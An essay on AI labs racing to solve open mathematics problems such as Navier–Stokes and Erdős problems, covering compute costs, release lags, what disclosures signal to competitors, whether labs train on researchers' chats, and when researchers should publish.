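Spending eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions. Nearly all of the money went to failed attempts. Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. The solutions were cheap, but nobody knew beforehand which problems would be solved. A company can more easily afford a hundred failures to find one success than a mathematician can. Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for a project on weaknesses in cryptography.

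About 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens went on Navier–Stokes. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that comes to $6.5 million, or about 30 times what Epoch spent on Astra across all 68 Erdős problems. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* gives the price of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as $40 per million output tokens, 20% below GPT-6 Astra, which must therefore have cost $50. The same price gives Willison's estimate of $15 million for all 300 billion tokens.

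A customer would have paid even more, because developers also charge for the text a model reads. The agents on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages that other agents could read, but OpenAI did not publish how much text the agents read.

It is unclear whether a researcher with GPT-6 Astra and $6.5 million would have found the proof. OpenAI does not report giving Astra the same problem and budget, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. The nearest evidence is a remark by Noam Brown of OpenAI, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In early August, Brown said that the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success, and that Astra had solved no Millennium problem. He added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem and could go much further. By September OpenAI had a better model and a far larger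 budget, so the change in outcome could be due to either.

Epoch's extra spending does not settle the question. More attempts solved some problems but not most, and Epoch ran its attempts separately, whereas OpenAI's agents could build on one another's work.

OpenAI's solution of the unforced Euler problem is better evidence that the model mattered. If the nearly 100 agents wrote at roughly the same rate as those on Navier–Stokes, their 50 hours of output would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at Astra's price. This rough guess leaves out any groups that tried the problem and failed. But a university department could raise that much, so money alone probably did not keep outsiders from the result.

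### Organisation and the choice of problems

There is little evidence on how much the organisation of agents matters, and it comes from small systems. Epoch's software lets a model delegate tasks to copies of itself and search a stored library of papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither feature improved on a basic agent with minimal tools in an earlier test on other open conjectures. In the second round of First Proof, the four systems earned passing grades on seven problems between them, at most one more than the best system alone. OpenAI (2026) says its unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model with no added software for searching through proof strategies.

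We can't infer much from this about a run with 10,000 agents. OpenAI would have to repeat that run without letting the agents exchange messages to find out what the messages added. Some of this advantage may reach customers anyway. OpenAI was already promoting Astra's ability to coordinate several agents over long periods before the model's release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra*.

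The choice of problems seems to matter more. In August, when OpenAI credited ten results to its internal version of Astra, it estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* suggests that this was the total for all ten, though Willison read it as the cost of each. Many researchers could have afforded either amount. OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

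Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable. After 24 hours, he said it had solved five of them with a generic prompt and no internet access. The critic Gary Marcus mocked OpenAI for having no control group. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician who worked on an earlier Epoch benchmark, suspected that Astra was not much better than Sol and that the ten results came from a concerted effort to get the most out of the model. thezvi thought it would have been more responsible to give Sol the same problems and a similar budget, but pointed out that Alpöge knew where to look.

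If Alpöge's solutions hold up, half of the ten results did not require OpenAI's private model, and OpenAI's advantage on those five was that its staff had tried them first. The comparison is imperfect because Alpöge works for Anthropic and did not say how much compute he used. Not every public model would have been enough. GPT-5.5 made little progress when the computer scientist Henry Yuen tried it on one of the ten about a month before OpenAI's announcement. That problem, a question about quantum games that Yuen had spent years on, seems from the numbering to be among the five that Fable solved.

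### The lead in time

A researcher may care more about how long she must wait for a private model than about how much better it is. Astra came out about five weeks after OpenAI published the ten Astra results on 1 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, dated 22 September, says Astra came out "earlier this month", and Willison had posted a comparison of its drawings by 4 September.

The gap for the Navier–Stokes model is longer. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September and released its next top public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ten weeks later, on 18 November Japanese time. OpenAI has not said whether this model found the proof. If Astra is weaker than the model that did, the lead lasted longer than ten weeks. OpenAI did not name the models behind the unit distance proof in May or the First Proof entries in February, so the gap for those two earlier results is unknown.

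These figures are also too low, because they start from the day of the announcement. OpenAI had Astra for some time before 1 August, since its staff had to find the results, write them up and check them.

Five weeks is long enough for nine runs of 88 hours each. The wait matters less to a researcher with a year of work left than to one who is nearly done. Buckmaster and Alpöge, for instance, would have needed the stronger model in the first days of September. By the time the public gets a model, the developer is likely to have the next one, so waiting for a release does not end the problem.

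A private model's lead can also disappear before its release. The five results that Fable reproduced took Alpöge one day, about a month before customers could use Astra.

The gap on the Erdős problems may have grown since Epoch's test, in which Astra solved five of the 68 across all attempts. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October, which The Next Web reported came from an unreleased model. But Epoch had limited money and published every failure, and without knowing OpenAI's budget and number of attempts, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the newer model.

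### What public models can already do

The private lead may not matter for many problems, because a public model is good enough. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Dave Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes giving Claude a well-known list of open problems in his field, algebraic combinatorics, and asking which three an AI was most likely to solve by itself. He then set Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to work on them. His instructions contained no mathematics, and when the models stopped, he mostly told them to keep going.

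The models made, at best, some progress on one problem and "solved" the other two in a couple of hours each. Anderson put "solved" in quotation marks because he had neither checked the proofs carefully nor had them verified in Lean. He said that if a journal editor had asked him for a quick opinion in the old days, he might well have judged the papers worth refereeing. Until someone checks the proofs, they are only weak evidence, because plausible proofs can be wrong, as OpenAI found with its answer to problem 2 of First Proof.

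If the proofs are right, Anderson did not need a private model, a large budget or thousands of agents. Claude even chose the problems for him. "Anyone can do what I did," he writes, "and therefore many people will." He concedes that a Millennium problem probably still takes millions of dollars in compute, but points out that 99% of mathematicians were never going to solve one. Most of them work on smaller questions like those on his list, where the competitor to worry about may be any colleague with a subscription.

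Two larger results also came from people outside OpenAI. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. In August, he and Buckmaster finished their forced Euler proof, before OpenAI began its run. The main OpenAI model they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved no problems in Epoch's test.

Epoch, by contrast, tested models working alone. The pair's choice of approach and knowledge of the subject may have made up for much of what Sol lacked, though they also used Claude, possibly an unreleased version.

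## What a disclosed result tells a competitor

Anyone who heard about Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof in August could have learned how the proof works (the content), that the problem is now solvable (the feasibility signal), or how far current models get with an expert directing them (the capability signal). Disclosures differ widely in how much of each they reveal. The table starts with the type of disclosure that reveals the most content.

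| Disclosure | Content | Feasibility signal | Capability signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | the whole argument | certain for this problem, often strong for related ones | strong, if the author names the model and says what it did |
| Partial progress | the finished steps, and usually where the gap is | strong, though the last step may be the hard one | strong, because it shows where the model got stuck |
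| Announcement without proof | whether the conjecture is true or false | as good as the announcer's reputation | some, if the announcer names the model |
| Rumour | little, perhaps the name of a method | weak, and possibly about the wrong problem | weak |
| List of open problems | the exact questions | none | none |
| Benchmark score | usually nothing about any open problem | weak, for problems of the same kind | strong, and easy to compare across models |

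Disclosing partial progress is riskier for the researcher than disclosing a full proof, even though it reveals less. With a full proof she gives away everything, but she already has priority for the theorem, and competitors can only take the follow-up work, as they did with Stadlmann's. With partial progress, a competitor gets the finished steps, knows where the gap is and has good reason to think somebody can close it, while the researcher has no claim yet to the final result.

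Others can use a full proof quickly. In May, OpenAI published its disproof of the unit distance conjecture along with an abridged version of the model's reasoning. Huang (2026) reports in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* that this inspired Bloom and three other academics to disprove another famous conjecture of Erdős's soon afterwards.

Even without seeing a proof, a competitor can usefully learn from an announcement whether a conjecture is true or false. A competitor who doesn't know has to try both to prove and disprove it, which Huang estimates would roughly double the computing required. The answer also affects what the announcement implies about the model. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician W. T. Gowers wrote that he could more easily imagine a model that lacked some essential mathematical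 abilities finding a counterexample than finding a proof. Bloom similarly wrote that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible", in comments quoted in the online discussion *An OpenAI model has disproven a central conjecture in discrete geometry*.

Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a public "Top 10 Erdős Problems" list on 16 April, about a month before it was resolved. He had expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually. Such a list doesn't show that a problem is feasible, and if anything a place on it means that good people have failed to solve it. But it gives a company precise targets that experts care about, which is why Anderson calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field".

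Some lists also make answers easy to check. Each problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems comes with a verifier, a program that tests proposed solutions, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers from Epoch. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody has found one, but a computer can check a candidate almost instantly, so a company can have a model make as many guesses as the company likes.

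### Why a public model's success matters to a lab

When a researcher succeeds with a public model, a lab with a stronger private model can infer that its model could probably do at least as much.

A private model's result is weak evidence of what a public model can do. In *LLMs and Napkin Problems*, Mitra (2026) describes trying GPT-5.5 on a couple of open problems from his old papers on network algorithms. He had tried this sort of thing before without real success, but OpenAI's unit distance result, which came from a private model, encouraged him to try again. GPT-5.5 could not solve the problems.

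A disclosed result from a public model sets an uncertain floor on what a lab can do with its own model. The result came from the public model and the person using it, so a lab that runs its own model without that person may fall short, as Sol did in Epoch's test without an expert in charge. The result may also have been partly luck, since a single reported success may have come after several unreported failures. A model that is better on average can still be worse on a particular problem.

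A lab that owns both the public model and a private one knows how the two compare, but it does not know how they compare with a rival's private model. A success with the public model is therefore better evidence for the lab than a similar success that a rival announces with an unnamed internal system.

### When a rumour makes a run worthwhile

Whether a signal changes what a lab does depends on costs. The following figures are invented for illustration.

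Suppose a lab values a solution to a famous problem at $50 million. A serious run costs $5 million, and the lab gives its model a 2% chance of success. On average the run would bring in $1 million, so the lab leaves the problem alone.

Then it hears a rumour that somebody outside has nearly solved the problem. The lab thinks such a rumour is ten times likelier if the problem is within its model's reach than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply its odds by ten:

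$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times 10\approx 0.204, \qquad \frac{0.204}{1+0.204}\approx 17\%.$$

At a 17% chance of success, the run brings in about $8.5 million on average and costs $5 million, so the lab goes ahead even though it has learned nothing about how to solve the problem.

If a run costs $2,000, the lab breaks even with a 0.004% chance of success. It would already have tried the problem when it put the chance at 2%, so the rumour changes nothing. Signals therefore matter most for problems that are expensive to attempt, like Navier–Stokes, rather than the Erdős problems that Astra solved.

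Whether a run is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to the value of a solution. A solution to an obscure problem might be worth only $20,000 to a lab, so a $2,000 run breaks even at a 10% chance of success, the same threshold as in the expensive case. Cheap runs do not protect a famous problem, but a researcher working on an obscure one may have more to lose from a hint than the price of a run suggests. The hint may also be how the lab first learns of her problem.

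The example leaves out the chance that the other party finishes first. If the rumour also persuades the lab that it has only an even chance of winning, the expected return drops to about $4.2 million and the run no longer pays. A lab that can finish in four days will worry much less about this than one that needs a year.

### Economic models of learning from a rival

Economists have studied this trade-off in models of research races. They describe the difficulty of a project by its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm still working on it will succeed. In older models the firms knew this rate, so a rival's progress could only be bad news. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, assumed instead that firms are unsure of the rate and that the project has an intermediate stage. A rival's success at that stage lowers a firm's chance of winning,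 because the rival is ahead, but it may also mean that the project is easier than the firm had feared, or as Choi puts it, "If you can do that, why not me?" Depending on which effect is larger, the firm may work harder or give up.

Choi also suggests that the model may explain why firms shelve innovations. The same reasoning applies to the mathematician with half a proof, who can avoid encouraging a competitor by not showing it.

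Disclosure affects the two sides differently when one has a much stronger model. A researcher's progress with a public model suggests to a lab that its own model can succeed too, and the lab has little reason to be discouraged because it can catch up fast. A researcher who hears that a lab is halfway there has more reason to be discouraged, since she is far behind and a private model's success does not show that she can succeed with a public one. Choi's model is about firms, but if its result extends to this case, disclosure would give the lab reason to enter races and the researcher reason to leave them.

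Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning*, studied what firms learn when nothing happens. Their firms also do not know the hazard rate, and they adjust their spending continuously. As time passes without a success, the firms become more pessimistic, spend less and may drop out. The simplest version of the idea takes a problem that is either solvable with current methods or not. If a firm starts with belief *p* that it is solvable, *n* firms work on it at a constant rate, and each would succeed at rate *λ* on a solvable problem, then after a time *t* without success the belief is

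$$p(t)=\frac{p\,e^{-n\lambda t}}{p\,e^{-n\lambda t}+1-p}.$$

For instance, a lab might start with a 50% belief that a problem is solvable, then see ten attempts fail, each of which would have had a 20% chance of success if it were. Its belief falls to about 10%. The formula also shows why the number of competitors has no simple effect. Malueg and Tsutsui found that firms with more competitors invest more at any given level of belief. But when more firms are searching, the same period without a success is stronger evidence that the problem can't be solved, so beliefs can also fall faster.

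One reported success with AI can remove much of the pessimism about an old open problem. The unit distance problem, for example, had been open since 1946. Decades of human failure make such a problem look discouraging, but they are weak evidence about what a new kind of model can do.

Better-informed firms may also pay less attention to their rivals. Awaya and Krishna argue that startups produce so many innovations at the expense of established firms because better information reduces the incentive to learn from a rival. A lab that has already tested its own model thoroughly on a problem has less to gain from an outsider's news about that problem.

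### The unit distance problem, solved again

After OpenAI's announcement in May, Anthropic employees said that their own unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could solve the unit distance problem too. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a carefully rescaled grid does slightly better, and conjectured that this was essentially the best possible. The three constructions give, for suitable positive constants,

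$$\text{Erdős: } n^{1+\frac{c}{\log\log n}} \qquad \text{OpenAI: } n^{1+\delta} \qquad \text{Mythos: } n^{1+c_0\frac{\log\log\log n}{\log\log n}}.$$

Erdős's grid works because many pairs of whole numbers *a* and *b* give the same value of *a*² + *b*², which means many steps across the grid have the same length. Anthropic's published proof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, replaces the whole numbers with larger number systems, where *u*² + *v*² = 1 has far more solutions. Each solution is a step of length one.

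This proof establishes less than OpenAI's. Its exponent still tends to 1 as *n* grows, but more slowly than the exponent in Erdős's conjectured bound, so it refutes that bound but leaves open the looser claim that the exponent tends to 1. OpenAI's exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, which refutes both. Litt called the Mythos result "a bit worse", according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, though Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. The gap is easy to close, because the blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explains that a change to the Mythos construction recovers the full strength of OpenAI's theorem.

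OpenAI had published its proof, so a model with access to the web could have looked it up. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's team gave the problem to isolated instances of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One instance then summarised the most useful ideas and passed them to further instances, which again worked independently. "Isolated" may mean that the instances could not reach the web, or only that they could not see one another's work. Mythos often took a different route, which is better evidence against copying, since a model that had copied OpenAI's proof would have got the stronger bound. But the people who set up the test knew that the conjecture was false, and if the prompt reflected this, Mythos had a substantial hint.

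A second repetition used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a harness called Colosseum, which carries partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the team switched off internet access and that, after 15 rounds, the system had written a 22-page draft using the same central ideas as OpenAI's proof. The paper describes the draft as "pursuing" a bound of OpenAI's type, which is a weaker claim than having a checked proof. If the draft is correct, finding the solution did not require a private model, at least once people knew that a solution existed.

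Huang's experiment with the sum-product conjecture is cleaner, because he ruled out copying and reported how often the model succeeded. The conjecture concerns the sums and products of pairs of numbers from a finite set. The numbers from 1 to *n* have few different sums but many different products, and the reverse is true for the powers of two. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that any set of *N* numbers has either nearly *N*² different sums or nearly *N*² different products. Bloom and his colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both counts fall clearly short of that.

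Huang gave the theorem to a version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April, before the first proof was public. He switched off web search and all other tools, told the model that the theorem had recently been proved and accepted, and asked it to plan a proof, write it out and review it. The model produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it pointed out the gap in its own argument. Huang checked the proofs himself. Two of them used a different construction from every public proof, which makes it hard to argue that the model was remembering an answer.

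The trials used 132,400 reasoning tokens on average, which would cost less than $70 even at ten times the price of GPT-6 Astra. So a public model could have disproved a famous conjecture at that cost about a month before anyone did.

In this experiment the model had only the information that the theorem was true and that somebody had proved it, with no content from the human proof. People at AI companies had also tried the problem. Alpöge announced that an agent built on Mythos had proved the theorem on its own, but did not report the cost or how often it succeeded. Bubeck published a transcript of GPT-5.5 Pro disproving the conjecture, in which a prompt supplied the unit distance proof and told the model to use the same approach. Huang points out that this prompt is a large mathematical hint.

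Huang told the model that a proof existed and did not test it without that hint. Asking for both a proof and a disproof would remove the hint about direction, at twice the cost, but nobody knows whether the model would have kept trying if told the problem was open. The experiment still shows how much the choice to try a problem can matter, since the same public model was available throughout May.

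Such quick repetitions might have happened even without the disclosure. After Roger Bannister ran the first official mile under four minutes in 1954, several others soon did too, and people often say he had shown them it was possible. *The 4-Minute Mile Effect*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that records at other distances followed the same pattern, with steady progress before and after a gap around the Second World War. Similarly, Mythos may have solved the unit distance problem because all the leading models were about to become good enough. This is hard to rule out, but it does not explain Huang's result, because his model did not improve between April and July.

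### Sweeps, false rumours and rival labs

Tao's warning about rumours, which Willison reproduced on 9 September, begins with his earlier worry that AI is using up good open problems and may make them scarce. He adds that the AI effort can now arrive "before the original research project has time to reach its full potential", and that if researchers stopped sharing, it would reverse centuries of open science and seriously damage the field in the long term.

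For Tao, the loss goes beyond who gets the credit. On 3 September, while OpenAI's agents were still running, he had published a case study of how an AI solution could harm a field, using Navier–Stokes as his example. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he imagined a company that runs the whole search internally without disclosing the process, so that the problem is technically solved but mathematics gains almost nothing.

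But a lab may not need a rumour if it can run its model on many open problems. OpenAI later ran an unreleased model on about 4,000 of them. Huang's result suggests that such sweeps were far from complete in May, since the sum-product conjecture was famous and took little compute to disprove. They have probably become much more thorough since.

Even when a lab sweeps thoroughly through open problems, news of outside progress has some value to it. With thousands of problems to cover, the lab will usually put little effort into each, and a small attempt that fails makes it more pessimistic about a larger one. Such news can reverse that pessimism. A sweep may also miss an unusual approach, so a researcher's most sensitive information is often the method she is using. It therefore matters whether OpenAI heard in September that the pair's approach used an outside force.

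Rumours are also unreliable, so a lab should discount them. In the worked example, a rumour justifies the run only if it is at least 5.4 times as likely when the problem is within reach as when it is not. If false rumours are common and the ratio is only three, the lab's estimate rises to about 6%, which is too low to justify the run. Labs should give each claim less weight as more people claim breakthroughs with AI.

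This argument has limits, since a false rumour was enough to start OpenAI's run in September. A company with enough compute can respond to a vague rumour by searching widely. This takes more compute than following an accurate tip, but a false rumour can still lead the company to put a large effort into problems whose researchers had disclosed nothing.

Labs may also react mostly to one another. Anthropic's work on unit distance followed an OpenAI announcement, and OpenAI began its September run after hearing what it believed was news about Anthropic's models. A rival's success threatens a company's reputation and sales in a way that a professor's does not. This would explain why labs respond so strongly to signals from other labs, even though a success with a public model is better evidence of what their own models can do.

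But labs have reacted to academics as well. Several companies rushed to improve on Stadlmann's result about primes, and employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI tried their models on the sum-product conjecture after Bloom and his colleagues had disproved it. In both cases the academics had already published a full proof and had priority. There is much less evidence of labs acting on unfinished work by someone who has only public models, which is the case that should worry a researcher most. The closest example is the September race, but one of the two researchers in it worked for Anthropic.

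## Unpublished work typed into a competitor's product

A lab doesn't have to rely on rumours about unfinished work that a researcher has typed into its chatbot. Mathematicians who use a public model give it drafts, half-proved lemmas and long records of what failed, all of which end up on the supplier's servers. Companies that host documents or email also hold unpublished drafts, but they don't usually try to prove the theorems in them, whereas OpenAI both sells the tool and competes in the research. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their project's drafts into Codex, and that he was paying OpenAI a large bill.

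A specialist's failed attempts may be as useful to a competitor as her drafts. A published paper leaves out most of them, but a year of chats shows which approaches she tried, why she dropped them and how she corrected the model's mistakes.

### Four ways the work could help the supplier

**Staff could read the sessions.** The best evidence that they did would be the company's own records of who accessed which account. Another sign would be a staff-written prompt containing an idea that appears in the user's sessions but in no published paper. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, as claiming that all the labs read users' chats and copy ideas every day, but the quoted remark includes no evidence.

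**Agents could retrieve the sessions** without any employee looking at them if the company gave them access to stored conversations. Its logs should then show what they opened. In 2025, Willison described a harmless version, in which Claude searches a user's own past chats and each search appears on screen as a tool call. A complete log of this kind from the September run would show whether any agent had opened a customer's conversation. The prompts that OpenAI offered to show the pair would only show what people told the agents, and the agents could have read other things afterwards.

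**The company could train a later model on the conversations** after removing names and account details. If it trains the model to predict the text, the model may later repeat parts of it. The company might instead turn the user's problem into an exercise that the model attempts many times. This would train the model on the problem the user is trying to solve, even if it never memorises a sentence of the chat.

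The company could find out whether a model was trained on unpublished work by searching its training data for a distinctive lemma and checking which versions of the model used that data. A researcher outside the company can only run a crude test, such as typing a made-up but memorable statement into a chat with training switched on and asking later models about it. If a later model reproduces the statement, and she has not put it anywhere else, training is the likely explanation. If it doesn't, the test shows little, because a model can learn from text that it cannot repeat.

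**The company could count which problems its users work on.** OpenAI's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026) reports that more than a million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced topics in science and mathematics, so the company already sorts usage by subject, at least roughly. It could sort much more finely. РБК-Україна's *Вчені знайшли найдивнішого користувача ChatGPT* describes a study in which researchers used a language model to classify the fiction in more than 500,000 anonymised ChatGPT conversations. One user still stood out, for spending months on stories about characters from the same video game.

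A sudden rise in long sessions on one open problem would suggest to a company that the problem might be solvable, even if nobody there read the sessions. An internal ranking of problems by usage would be evidence that the company exploits such signals, as would a list of targets that included problems not mentioned in any public list, paper or talk.

### What OpenAI said about the pair's data

On 8 September, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it, and that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It also said that it could not rule out, though it was unlikely, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products helped improve our models".

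The two statements are compatible because they concern different times. The first is about the September run and denies that any person or agent looked up the pair's sessions. The second is about how the model became as good as it was. If OpenAI had earlier stripped the names from Buckmaster's conversations and added them to its training data, they could have affected the model without anybody opening his account in September. Without the names, the company may also have no easy way to tell whose conversations it used, which would explain why it couldn't simply say no. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's exact process for de-identifying data is not publicly clear. Neither statement clearly covers counts of what users are working on.

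A day later the company made a stronger claim, telling The New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. That period includes 15 August, when the pair obtained their Euler proof, but excludes most of their year of work. The statement does not mention Alpöge's prompts.

OpenAI may have been able to say this because of a training cut-off date, though this is a guess, since the statement gives no reason. If OpenAI had trained on no conversations from after early July, it could rule out all later ones without checking anyone's account. The internal investigation that OpenAI says cleared the pair's Codex drafts would cover what the statement leaves out if it included both people and the whole year.

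The dates also make it unlikely that the model learned the pair's last and most valuable ideas through training. OpenAI began training the new model on 28 August, 13 days after the Euler proof. To be in the data from the start, the relevant chats would have had to be collected, de-identified and filtered in that time. The pair had chosen the forced route much earlier, and OpenAI's two-month statement does not rule out that the model learned of that choice from earlier chats. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that Buckmaster said in October it was still unclear whether mathematicians were unknowingly supplying information that let the models finish first.

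### Andreas Thom's complaint

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Dresden University of Technology, had asked OpenAI about his own chats a month earlier. One of the ten results OpenAI announced on 1 August was the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations, such as the symmetries of a shape, that can be combined and undone. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy, with different elements matched to permutations that disagree almost everywhere. For about 27 years, nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

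Thom and Gábor Kun had published work on one approach to the question. In the months before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had been discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. He emailed Mark Sellke and Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether those conversations were in the training data, or accessible to the system while it worked on the proof. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Sellke answered this question in one line, "that did not happen".

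Taken literally, the reply denies both. Thom came to doubt this in September, when OpenAI admitted it could not rule out training in the case of Buckmaster and Alpöge. He now thinks Sellke answered only the question about direct access, and in hindsight calls the reply dishonest. But Sellke may have had good grounds for denying both, since the two cases involved different models and months, and OpenAI may have been able to rule out training in one but not the other. Thom wants OpenAI to disclose its basis for the denial. As of 10 September, the company had not publicly responded.

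Thom has stopped short of claiming proof. His main reason for suspicion is the route that Astra took. Most researchers favoured methods from the theory of quantum games, so he was surprised that the model chose his and Kun's approach and had such "detailed command of our techniques", in his words as quoted by The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*

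Published papers could explain this just as well. According to Scientific American, the key step in Astra's proof combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper, and Thom co-authored the second. A model trained on both may well try a route that most specialists had neglected. A step in Astra's proof that appeared in Thom's chats but nowhere in print would be much stronger evidence. If he kept the chats, he can look for such a step without OpenAI's help.

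### Whether a few conversations can change a large model

A common reply to these worries is that one person's chats are a tiny part of a model's training data. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a researcher's sessions over a year come to 3 million tokens and the training data to 10 trillion. Her share is then 0.00003%, which seems too little to make a model better at mathematics in general.

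In a small specialism, though, her share of the text on the subject matters more. If the public literature on her approach is 20 papers of 30,000 tokens each, it totals only 600,000 tokens, and her sessions would make up more than 80% of the model's training text on the approach.

Training on her chats might not teach the model her idea. The company may filter them out, and much of their text would be repetition and failed attempts. The model may also see the published papers several times, along with other work that discusses them. But a competitor may need very little from her. Huang's model disproved the sum-product conjecture after he told it only that somebody had done so. Similarly, training on her chats might make a model slightly more likely to try an unpopular approach, even if it retained none of her lemmas.

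The effect of such a nudge depends on how likely the model was to try the approach anyway. If each agent tries it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents does so is

$$1-(1-q)^{10{,}000}.$$

When *q* is 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 10%. If training on her chats raises *q* tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the chance rises to 63%. A few conversations could therefore determine whether a large run finds the approach. But if *q* was already 1 in 1,000, some agent would almost certainly have tried it without training on her chats.

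In practice the agents are not independent. OpenAI's staff encouraged different groups to explore different approaches, which made it more likely that some group would try an unusual one. The approaches in both disputes were also in published papers. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI gave some groups the forced versions of the problem anyway. It is least convincing for an idea that exists only in one researcher's chats.

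### What the terms cover and what a researcher can do

OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what enterprise customers type or on the answers they get, according to Axios. On a personal ChatGPT account, training is on unless the user opts out. The opt-out covers only new ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks, so when Thom switched training off on 29 June, the change did not cover his earlier chats. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

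Anthropic also lets Claude users opt out, except for conversations its safety filters flag. The terms can differ between a personal subscription, a university's business account and an API account, through which a researcher's own software calls the model. So she should check the terms for the account she uses, including how long the company keeps her text.

She should save copies of her chats before changing any settings. Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, lost two years of work when he turned off ChatGPT's data consent option, according to Futurism's *Scientist Horrified as ChatGPT Deletes All His Research*. He says there was no warning, but OpenAI says it asks users to confirm before it permanently deletes a chat. Dated copies would also help her show later what she had typed and when.

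Opting out covers only training. The company still has to process her text, and she has to trust it not to count her topics or let staff or agents look at her sessions. No outsider can check whether the company honours the setting or what it did with older conversations. Examining the proof itself may not help either. Vijay Keswani of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi told The Indian Express that there are no reliable tools for tracing how a model arrived at an output. *A Modest Proposal* calls on mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document its training data, prompts and dates, but the company currently decides what to release.

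Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* reports that a federal court in New York, in a copyright case, ordered OpenAI to preserve every ChatGPT conversation log and later to produce chat logs. So records that could settle a dispute like Thom's may exist, though few mathematicians would sue to see them. The article also describes a risk for researchers who want patents, because typing an invention into a consumer chatbot may count as public disclosure.

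A researcher who wants to keep an idea from the supplier can run a freely downloadable model on her own machines, though it will usually be weaker than the best commercial ones. Or she can use the commercial model for routine lemmas and keep the main idea out of the chat. The second option protects her best against a leak, but she gets no help with the hardest part.

A researcher can also work with the lab openly. Buckmaster had once worked with DeepMind under a formal agreement, but he had none with OpenAI. The Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger took a problem about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei, to OpenAI in early 2026. The public GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues spent a week checking the calculations by hand and turning them into a paper, which two OpenAI employees coauthored, according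 to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). He had to show the company his problem, but he got access to the stronger model and was still an author of the paper. His invitation came from a former student who worked at OpenAI, and most researchers have no such contact.

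## When a researcher should publish, wait or keep quiet

Most researchers have no arrangement like Strominger's, so they have to decide when to show unfinished work. Waiting gives a researcher time to finish the argument and explain it well, but somebody else may publish first. Posting early records the date of her work but gives every competitor the same material. The better choice depends partly on how quickly a lab can turn a tip into a proof.

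### A race with a head start

Suppose the researcher finishes at an average rate *a* (one-thirtieth per day if she needs 30 days on average) and the lab at a rate *b*. She works for *h* days before the lab begins. Suppose also that each side is equally likely to finish on any given day, however long it has already been working. She then wins with probability

$$P = 1 - e^{-ah}\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

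The researcher loses only if she fails to finish during her head start and the lab then finishes first. The probability that she fails to finish during her head start is *e*^(−*ah*). Because past effort makes no difference, the race in effect starts afresh once both sides are working, and the lab then finishes first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), its share of the combined rate. The lab's overall chance of winning is the product of these two probabilities.

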